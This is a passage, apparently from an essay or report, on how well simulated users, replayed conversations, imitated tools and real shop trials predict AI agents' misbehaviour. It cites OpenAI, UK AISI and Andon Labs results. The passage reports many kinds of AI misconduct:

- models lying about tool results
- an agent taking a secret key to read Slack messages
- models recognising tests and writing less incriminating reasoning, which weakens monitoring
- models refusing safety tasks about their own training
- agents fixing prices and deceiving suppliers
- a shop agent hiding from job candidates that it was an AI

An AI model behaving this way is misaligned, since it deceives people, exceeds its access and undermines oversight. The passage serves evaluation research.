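The human data in both studies also has a weakness, because the participants were acting out shopping problems that were not their own. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62.2% of failures to the user in a sample of human conversations and 40% in a simulated sample. Some of those human failures may be slips in following a script, which a customer with a real faulty thermostat would not make.

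Liu and colleagues avoided role-play by comparing simulators with 1,000 real chatbot conversations. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while models given an ordinary persona wrote between 309 and 2,102 and gave far more praise. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came much closer overall, though its training data included the collection that supplied some of the study's conversations. In the τ-bench comparison, however, UserLM had one of the lower scores, 62.0. It struggles with complicated briefs and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. By contrast, *SimulatorArena* (2025), which studied tasks such as mathematics tutoring, concluded that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people. A simulator's fidelity in one setting is thus weak evidence of its fidelity in another.

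### The human traits that matter most for safety

Safety testers often care less about the average customer than about people who put an agent under pressure. Researchers have measured some of the relevant traits but can only guess at others.

**Persistence** matters because an agent that refuses a bad request once may give in on the fifth attempt. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured the first step of persistence, which is whether users object in their next message. He took real chats in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and had language models write the user's reply. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while a simulator running on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

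This simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken claim, the simulator objected 58.1% of the time, while real users objected 12.2% of the time. In a chat about black holes, the real user repeated a faulty argument that the assistant had just endorsed, while the model playing that user refuted it. A flattering agent would therefore meet much more resistance in this sandbox than from the public, and a tester might wrongly conclude that users will correct it. Language models judged which claims were correct, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

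Other simulators behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 responded to being challenged roughly as real users did, but objected about twice as often overall. These results don't measure how long people keep pushing, so any claim about the fifth attempt is still an inference.

There is some direct evidence on how simulated people compare with people who have real stakes in a decision. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulators with 2,790 real sales conversations whose purchase outcomes were known. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The mismatch was greatest for customers who decided not to buy. A sandbox would therefore probably understate how many customers a pushy sales agent drives away, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of spending one's own money from other differences.

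Researchers have partly measured simulated users' lack of boredom. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were too active, too positive, and poor at reproducing the quiet ways people reject things. They were also too similar to one another. Variation within one real person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the variation between people, but for simulated users the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87. Boredom matters for safety because a bored user may approve an agent's every request without reading it. Simulators plausibly underestimate how often this happens, but this has not been measured.

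**Suspicion** determines how often a person catches a dishonest agent, so it corresponds to the catch rate in the earlier cheating example. Huang counted doubting questions as pushback, which captures suspicion only when users voice it. It is unknown whether simulated users are as likely as real ones to quietly check a claim with their bank.

The τ-bench comparisons provide little evidence about how well models simulate **malicious users**, because they were designed around honest customers. Seshadri and colleagues told participants not to make up information, but fraudsters rely heavily on doing so. Some models would refuse to play a fraudster, as Claude Opus 5 did in the persuasion exercise, while a willing model might deceive better than most people. Simulations could therefore either understate or overstate the threat from human fraudsters.

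Evidence on **coordination among people** is also missing. Each simulated customer in τ-bench has one private conversation with the agent and no contact with other customers. If a real customer discovers that an agent gives a discount to anyone who claims to be a nurse, thousands of others may know by that evening. A tester could give simulated customers a shared message board, but would have to guess how quickly real people pass on such tricks and how many would use them.

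### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Defenders of simulation can accept all these differences and reply that a simulation with a consistent error is still useful, like a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. Testers need to know the size of the error, but measuring it takes far fewer conversations with people than replacing the simulation would.

Take an invented example. An agent succeeds on 80% of 2,000 tasks with simulated users. The tester picks 100 of those tasks at random and runs them both ways. On these, the agent succeeds 82% of the time with simulated users and 73% with people, so the simulation is 9 points too generous. The corrected estimate for all the tasks is

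$$80 - (82 - 73) = 71\%.$$

The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often simulated users and people get the same result on the same task. Suppose they disagree on only nine of the 100 tasks, with the simulated user succeeding each time. The 95% interval is then roughly 65% to 77%, narrower than the 64% to 82% or so from the 100 human results alone. But if they disagree on 25 tasks, with the simulated user succeeding on 17 and the person on eight, the corrected interval is about 61% to 81%, slightly wider than if the tester had ignored the 2,000 simulated conversations.

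*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) showed that correcting for models' bias can work on real data, though for opinion surveys and not for agents. Zerhoudi had six language models answer 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries, calculated the models' average error for each answer option in seven countries, and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The typical error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. When Zerhoudi shuffled the corrections between questions, the error rose to 24.6, so the benefit came from knowing the models' bias on each question.

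His results also give a reason to avoid the shortcut of running several simulators and trusting them when they agree. About 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six models, so the models can agree and still be wrong.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess. Most of the participants had help from one of three language models, and the researchers later had simulated patients consult the same models. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, while participants who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Across the ten scenarios, the simulated scores had essentially no relationship with the human ones, so subtracting the average gap of about 26 points still wouldn't show where people were likely to go wrong.

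### When the correction stops working

Testers usually want to know about a new agent, but they derive the correction from an old one. Huang's figures show how this can go wrong if the two agents challenge users at different rates. His gpt-6-luna simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time whatever the assistant did, which was 6.6 points more often than real users after a challenge and 18.9 points more often after an endorsement. If an old agent challenged users in 20% of such exchanges and endorsed them in the rest, real users would push back about 10.7% of the time, so the tester would learn to subtract 16.4 points.

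If a franker agent challenged users in 80% of the exchanges, real users would push back about 18% of the time. The simulator would still give 27.1% and the corrected estimate would still be 10.7%, so the correction would hide the change that the tester was looking for.

A more capable agent could shift the error in either direction. If the old agent did worse with people than with simulated users because people left out details, a new one that asks better questions may close the gap, and the old correction would underrate the new agent. If the new agent is better at spotting which customers won't check its claims, the gap in honesty may widen. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes another problem, confounding. Changing the experimental condition can also change the kind of person the language model imitates, so the two sets of simulated users are no longer comparable.

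Some evidence suggests that corrections could carry over. *PRISM-X* (2026) repeated a human experiment with a simulated twin of each participant, built from the person's demographics and stated values. Huang reports that people and their twins responded to changes by similar amounts. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* also tested five of its simulators with a second agent, and their ranking mostly held. But it had no people talk to that agent, so it could not check whether the size of the error had changed.

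Rare behaviour is harder still, because a small human sample will usually miss it, leaving the tester with no human rate to correct towards. If an agent threatens one real customer in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 human conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one threat. If it threatens only customers who are truly furious, and simulated customers never are, running more simulations won't reveal the threats.

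Testers can reduce these problems by repeating the human comparison for every new agent and by drawing more of the shared tasks from situations where misconduct seems likely, as long as they then weight the results to match normal use. The human participants would still be volunteers playing a part, whereas records of real conversations include people with a grudge or with their own savings at risk. This is one reason to replay those records with a new model.

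## Simulations built from records of real use

Deployment simulation is the strongest counterexample to the critics' third premise, that better simulation cannot remove the difference between simulated counterparts and real ones. Real people wrote every message that the tested model has to answer, so the tester doesn't have to correct for a simulated customer who is too polite or too patient. OpenAI published the method in June 2026 and compared its forecasts with what its models did after release.

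### From recorded conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out a procedure for a developer who is about to replace an old model with a new one:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and keeps each conversation up to and including that message. This part is the prefix.
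2. The new model writes the next reply, in place of the one the old model gave.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another language model, the grader, checks the new replies for each listed behaviour. The share that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the developer compares the two rates.

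The tests used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, eleven were harmful content or harmful ways of treating users, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

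The researchers registered forecasts in advance only for GPT-5.4, and made the others in hindsight. They filed one set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set, but a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first.

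### How close the forecasts came

The study measures error as a ratio, so that it treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}},\ \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}}\right).$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaves in 10 replies out of 100,000, a forecast of either 15 or 6.67 would have an error of that size. The largest errors were around tenfold or more, and the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

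Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the quality varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
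| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. The last two would have misled a developer, because they predicted large falls in behaviours that became more common. The final row shows the behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which had the largest forecast error for GPT-5.4, at 21.

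A simple alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Deployment simulation was more accurate than this guess on only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that it was more accurate on eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be, and picking them afterwards guarantees that the no-change guess does badly on them. The better argument for replaying conversations is that a no-change guess can never predict a rise in misbehaviour, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the rise in lies about tools.

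The study also compared the forecasts with an older test that OpenAI uses for launch decisions, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the older prompts did so in seven (54%).

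Deployment simulation's advantage is smaller than it looks, because three of the older prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they had drawn no unsafe replies from either model and so predicted no change. In the other ten cases, deployment simulation was right nine times and the older prompts seven. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the two methods were about equally good, with eight and nine correct out of 14. Deployment simulation also gives a rate for each behaviour directly, while results from the older prompts need a separate conversion because the prompts are deliberately unrepresentative.

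Less evidence supports the audit for unlisted behaviours. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in hindsight that their audit would have caught it before release. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the period, so the evidence is one success with a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4 they found nothing new, and concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. That conclusion depends on the audit catching every behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample.

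### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, for instance if a search tool works differently. It can also be wrong because conversations change once the new model is available. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations and again on prefixes from its own. Let $F$ be the rate of misbehaviour in the first replay, $S$ the rate in the second, and $R$ the rate in GPT-5.4's real replies. Then

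$$\frac{F}{R} = \frac{F}{S}\times\frac{S}{R}.$$

The ratio $S/R$ compares replayed and real replies from the same model to the same kind of conversation, so it measures faults in the replay environment. The ratio $F/S$ keeps the environment fixed and changes only the conversations. The errors can cancel out. For example, if the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

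Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives a median environment error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software too much.

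For single replies in ordinary chats, these results count against the third premise. The worst differences between simulation and reality came mostly from faults engineers can work on. The results may not hold for larger jumps between models, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates on many measures and people used them for similar things.

### Replaying old public conversations

Private records are available only to the company that holds them. To see whether outsiders could use the method, the researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

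Although the WildChat conversations were about two years old, replaying them gave an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private records. The replay also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the WildChat prefixes set off calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. The chats predate that behaviour by well over a year, so a replay can reveal a new model's behaviour even when the records contain no examples of it.

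For six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two thirds of its conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so they contain few of the long tasks in which an agent might hide a failure.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers. Hiding this text from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. The error in judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty roughly tripled.

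Public records do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the replay and Petri rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.973). An invented setting may therefore rank models well even if it gives the wrong rates of behaviour. But both methods may mostly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, and reveal little about dangerous behaviour.

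### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

One reason to use real conversations is that a model is less likely to recognise them as a test. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of runs in every group of traditional tests. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

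The researchers also searched the model's chains of thought for remarks about being in an alignment test. They found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed conversations and 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 replayed its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the previous replies, and the new model might notice that those replies don't sound like its own. The near-perfect match in the figures doesn't rule out that possibility.

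### Agents with imitated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. The tester usually can't restore all those systems to their earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

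OpenAI's answer was to have a second language model imitate the tools. When the tested agent issues a command, this tool simulator writes the result that the command would probably have produced. The researchers tried it on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent, replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.5. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original record, so that it could repeat the real result whenever the new agent issued the same command
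- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run harmless commands
- a searchable database of real tool results from other tasks
- permission to read from network services but not to change anything

To measure realism, they showed another model, the discriminator, a real and a replayed ending to the same task and asked which was real. When the replay was made without this help, the discriminator mistook it for the real ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In later tests with GPT-5.6 and a newer discriminator, the figure was 42%, so the replay was still hard to spot, but the discriminator did better than chance.

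A simulated tool result can be convincing but wrong. Suppose the real system would have denied the agent access to a folder, but the simulator produces a plausible list of files instead. The discriminator may not flag the result, yet the agent never faces the obstacle that might have led it to look for someone else's password. Comparing rates of misbehaviour in the replays and in real use is therefore a better check than asking whether a replay looks real. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4, its rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched the real ones.

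The method has also produced at least one correct forecast about agents. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI used replays to predict that it would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then monitored its employees' real use and found an increase similar to the one it had predicted. Some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which made the prediction easier.

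The most recent use of the method shows how its weaknesses can combine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, a difference too large to be due to chance. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

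But Astra's reasoning suggested that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. The imitated tools may have revealed the replay, or Astra may be more likely to suspect a test than the mix of models that produced those records. Even without the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

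The grader is a more worrying source of doubt. It relies on the chain of thought to identify misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the grader missing more misbehaviour. This is probably a bigger problem for subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work, than for destructive acts, which OpenAI's tests suggest are usually visible from the actions alone.

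### A simulated AI laboratory

Replay can only test a model in situations where people have already used an earlier model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to study a situation that is still rare, in which an AI system has the chance to sabotage safety research at the company that built it, so AISI invented one and tried to make it look real.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and worked on tasks such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. Sonnet 4.5 ran the simulation through Petri, playing the user and writing the tool results. Petri had often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so the team studied how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code,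 communicates with Anthropic's servers and copied the agent's tools and working habits.

The researchers first checked how realistic the setting was, separately from the sabotage scenarios. They took ordinary tasks from the institute's use of Claude Code, ran them again in the simulation, and asked models to pick the simulated version out of each pair. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. A simulation with an invented user and invented tool results can therefore look almost real to current models, at least on ordinary coding work.

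The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise. When asked, the Claude models could reliably tell them from real use, often citing the task's high stakes and sensitive subject. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* therefore distinguishes suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. Better tools and users can reduce the first, but the second remains however well the tester builds the environment.

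The models mentioned that they might be in a test much less often when nobody asked. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked, Opus 4.5 was at least as good as Sonnet 4.5 at spotting the tests. A tester who counted only spontaneous remarks would conclude that Opus 4.5 recognized fewer tests, when it may just have commented on them less. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the institute could not read its chain of thought.

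Souly and colleagues argue that a test that makes a model suspicious still represents real use if the same task would make the model equally suspicious there. That argument works for tasks that models will actually receive after release, but it is weaker for scenarios that a tester has made more dramatic to provoke misconduct.

The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of them and found only false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 openly refused many of the safety tasks, sometimes on the grounds that they should not take part in their own training. The absence of sabotage is modest evidence of good conduct, since a capable model might attempt it only when confident of success.

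### Recorded counterparts cannot react

Deployment simulation uses real counterparts, but it uses what they said to someone else. Take an invented negotiation in which an AI agent buys parts from a supplier. In the recorded version, the old model never lies:

| Turn | Old model | Supplier's recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers $8 a part | Asks for $11 |
| 2 | Offers $9 | Comes down to $10 |
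| 3 | Accepts $10 | Confirms the order |

A tester replays the first turn with a new model, which offers $8 and falsely claims that a rival supplier has quoted $7. A real supplier might ask to see the quote, match it or walk away, but the recorded supplier can only ask for $11, because that is how the supplier answered an honest offer in the original exchange.

OpenAI's method avoids this mismatch by generating only one reply from each prefix. If the tester also samples the second turn, the new model starts from the original record, in which the buyer made an honest offer of $8. At the third turn, it starts from a record with two honest offers. The replay can catch the false claim at the first turn, but it can't show how the new model would act after making it.

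Suppose that the new model makes this false claim in 20% of negotiations, that suppliers respond by asking for proof half the time, and that the model then forges a quote in 40% of those cases. It would forge a document in

$$0.20 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 = 4\%$$

of real negotiations. If none of the recorded buyers ever made such a claim, no recorded supplier asked them to prove it, and the replay would find no forgeries however many negotiations the tester used. Larger samples help with behaviour that is rare in the records, but they can't supply a situation that the records lack.

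The tester could have a language model write the supplier's answers, but this simulated supplier would have the same weaknesses as simulated users. OpenAI accepts these weaknesses in some of its other tests. For mental health and self-harm, it uses simulated users whose messages change in response to the model, because some problems may appear only in long exchanges.

For ordinary chats, the missing reactions seem to matter less than this example suggests. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. They also compared GPT-5.4's own conversations, which include people's reactions to its earlier replies, with GPT-5.2's. Switching between the two sets changed the rates of misbehaviour by a factor of about 2.5 at most. But people asking ChatGPT for help rarely have a reason to bargain with it or catch it out, whereas suppliers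 and rival agents do, and the study did not test dealings with them.

After release, records of the new model's use will include false claims and suppliers asking for proof, so replaying them can test how the next model responds to such requests. The records always lag one model behind, which is tolerable if each model behaves much like the last. But if a new model is the first to bluff, the records won't show how suppliers react, and it will first be asked for proof by real suppliers after release.

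A new kind of product has no records of earlier use. When Andon Labs put an AI manager in charge of its café in Stockholm, it could not have replayed years of conversations between AI managers and their staff. A similar problem arises when a model becomes capable enough for people to trust it with new work, because the records from its weaker predecessor leave out the jobs that people kept for themselves.

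## What trials in the real world have shown

Without records to replay, a developer must either simulate the parties an agent deals with or let it deal with real ones. The critics' fourth premise, that real-world trials reveal what simulations miss, is a reason to use real ones. The closest thing to a direct test of this premise is two vending businesses, one simulated and one real, that Andon Labs set up within months of each other and ran on almost the same code.

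### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench, the forerunner of the Arena test, in February 2025. As Axel Backlund and Petersson describe it, a single agent runs one vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee, as in the Arena. It finds products with a real search engine, emails wholesalers, and instructs a second agent that does the physical work, such as stocking the machine and collecting cash. When the agent emails a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply using public information about that company.

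The customers are simulated with an equation, so they can't complain, haggle or ask for something else. For each product, GPT-4o sets a usual price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, a drink priced 10% above usual sells about 20% less. Software then adjusts the sales for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise.

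Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

The real shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers roughly the shop's first month, in spring 2025, when it was run by Claudius, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Employees paid real money and talked to Claudius on Slack, a workplace chat service. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Backlund recalls that the team reused the simulation's code almost exactly and swapped out the simulated parts. Petersson estimates that the work took about three days.

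Even this shop was partly simulated. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and the email tool could not send real emails. The Vending-Bench paper also tested an older Claude model than the one that ran the office shop, so the two businesses are closely matched but don't provide a controlled comparison.

### Which failures appeared where

Most of the collapses in the simulation started when the agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. When its helper couldn't find them, the agent treated this as a crisis instead of waiting a few hours. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and reported this to the FBI as cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with "total nuclear legal intervention" over goods that had in fact arrived. In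 another run, o3-mini stopped using its tools properly and spent about 1,300 messages writing out what it meant to do.

Claudius kept the office shop stocked but lost money, largely because it was too obliging. Employees talked it into giving out discount codes and got some items free, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days.

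Customers in the original Vending-Bench could not talk the agent into anything because they had no way to speak to it. The simulation missed this kind of interaction, but that is weak evidence that simulations cannot do better, since a language model can easily play a customer who begs for a discount. The designers didn't know they needed such a customer. Backlund says they expected Claudius to choose snacks by studying sales figures, but requests for odd special items produced most of what they learned.

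The strangest episode also occurred only in the office. On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after claiming that someone had altered it for an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know the cause, but notes that Claudius had discovered some real deceptions in the set-up, such as Slack messages presented as email. The simulated parts of the real trial may therefore have contributed to the confusion.

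Some failures appeared in both the simulation and the real world. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. When Andon Labs' staff were slow to respond to refund requests, an agent acting as chief executive filled its reasoning with capital letters, skulls and a "nuclear payment apocalypse". A similar cause had produced a similar failure in the simulation months earlier, when an agent waited for an answer that never came and its language grew steadily more extreme.

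Agents in both settings also mistook plans for completed actions. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists placed orders with an agent called Vendo. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

| Failure | Simulated business | Real business |
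|---|---|---|
| Treats a planned delivery or purchase as complete | Yes | Yes |
| Becomes more extreme when nobody replies | Yes | Yes |
| Stops trading for most of a run | Yes | Not reported |
| Gives stock away under social pressure | Impossible in the first version | Yes |
| Claims to be a person with a body | Not reported | Yes |
| Forms price cartels with rival agents | Yes, in the Arena | No rival agents to collude with |

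The last row shows that a real trial can miss things too. Claude models have repeatedly colluded in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices but no longer lied or sought power, as Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had. Both behaviors returned in the next model tested. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

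The lies in the two settings also differed. In the August 2025 report, nearly all the deception involved agents making something up to please a customer. For example, an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and kept up the story when an Andon Labs founder challenged it. In the Arena, agents lied to gain an advantage. The Arena results come from newer models, so the difference may not be due to agents facing simulated rivals instead of real customers. The founders think recent training has made models less like eager assistants, which could explain the change by itself.

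The simulation now reflects some lessons from the shops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a full simulated year and includes hostile suppliers. This version can detect some of the gullibility that office workers exposed. In it, Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. *AutoVend* (2026) lists further simulations of online shops and a supermarket. In these cases the real trials were most useful for working out what to simulate.

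### Bigger shops and stranger problems

In Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), the office business moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gained better tools, and opened shops in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before giving a quote.

Claudius also got a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash with orders to enforce financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

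Employees repeatedly led Claudius into mistakes. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the new manager's name, it wrongly concluded that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic then gave Wall Street Journal reporters access to the system, and they persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, as Il Sole 24 Ore reports.

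The onion contract is better evidence for the critics than the discounts are. Any designer could easily have predicted that customers would haggle, but hardly any would have written a scenario about onion futures. Real people found the gap because they were curious, had months to experiment with the system, and could ask for anything.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna controlled hiring, stock, prices and dealings with suppliers, while human attendants served customers. Within two weeks, Luna had made staff scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders.

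Luna's treatment of job candidates is more relevant to propensity. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna didn't tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring. These applicants had something at stake, and Luna seems to have believed the shop was real. In *On Running a Real Business*, the shop's agent wrote that Andon Labs could have given it a simulation but had given it "a real lease, real employees, real consequences". The concealment is thus harder to excuse as play-acting than anything in the Arena, although a simulation with job interviews might have revealed it too.

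The AI manager of the café in Stockholm, Mona, made mistakes of physical common sense. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A simulator would have to model the kitchen in some detail to catch such errors, whereas the baristas noticed them at once.

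By June 2026, the founders thought the original task was nearly solved. "I don't actually think humans can do much better", Petersson told Lichtenberg about the office vending machine. Yet in the podcast interview, he said that models were still far worse than a person at Vending-Bench. Both statements could be true, because running a real vending machine may have become easier than running the simulated one. The simulation now includes fraudulent suppliers, and its agents get no help, while the real agents have staff who restock the shelves, check purchases and step in when customers cause trouble.

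### Andon Labs' case for real deployments

Andon Labs argues that safe AI systems need grounding in data from the real world because real people behave in ways that neither the designers nor the model expect. As Backlund puts it, "Humans are just out of distribution." A closed simulation can therefore leave out the information that matters most. Buteau quotes Petersson as saying that a complete sandbox such as Vending-Bench "wouldn't really cut it because it's not enough information". The company reasons that if failures will appear only in use, it is better to find them in a few small shops before agents run large businesses.

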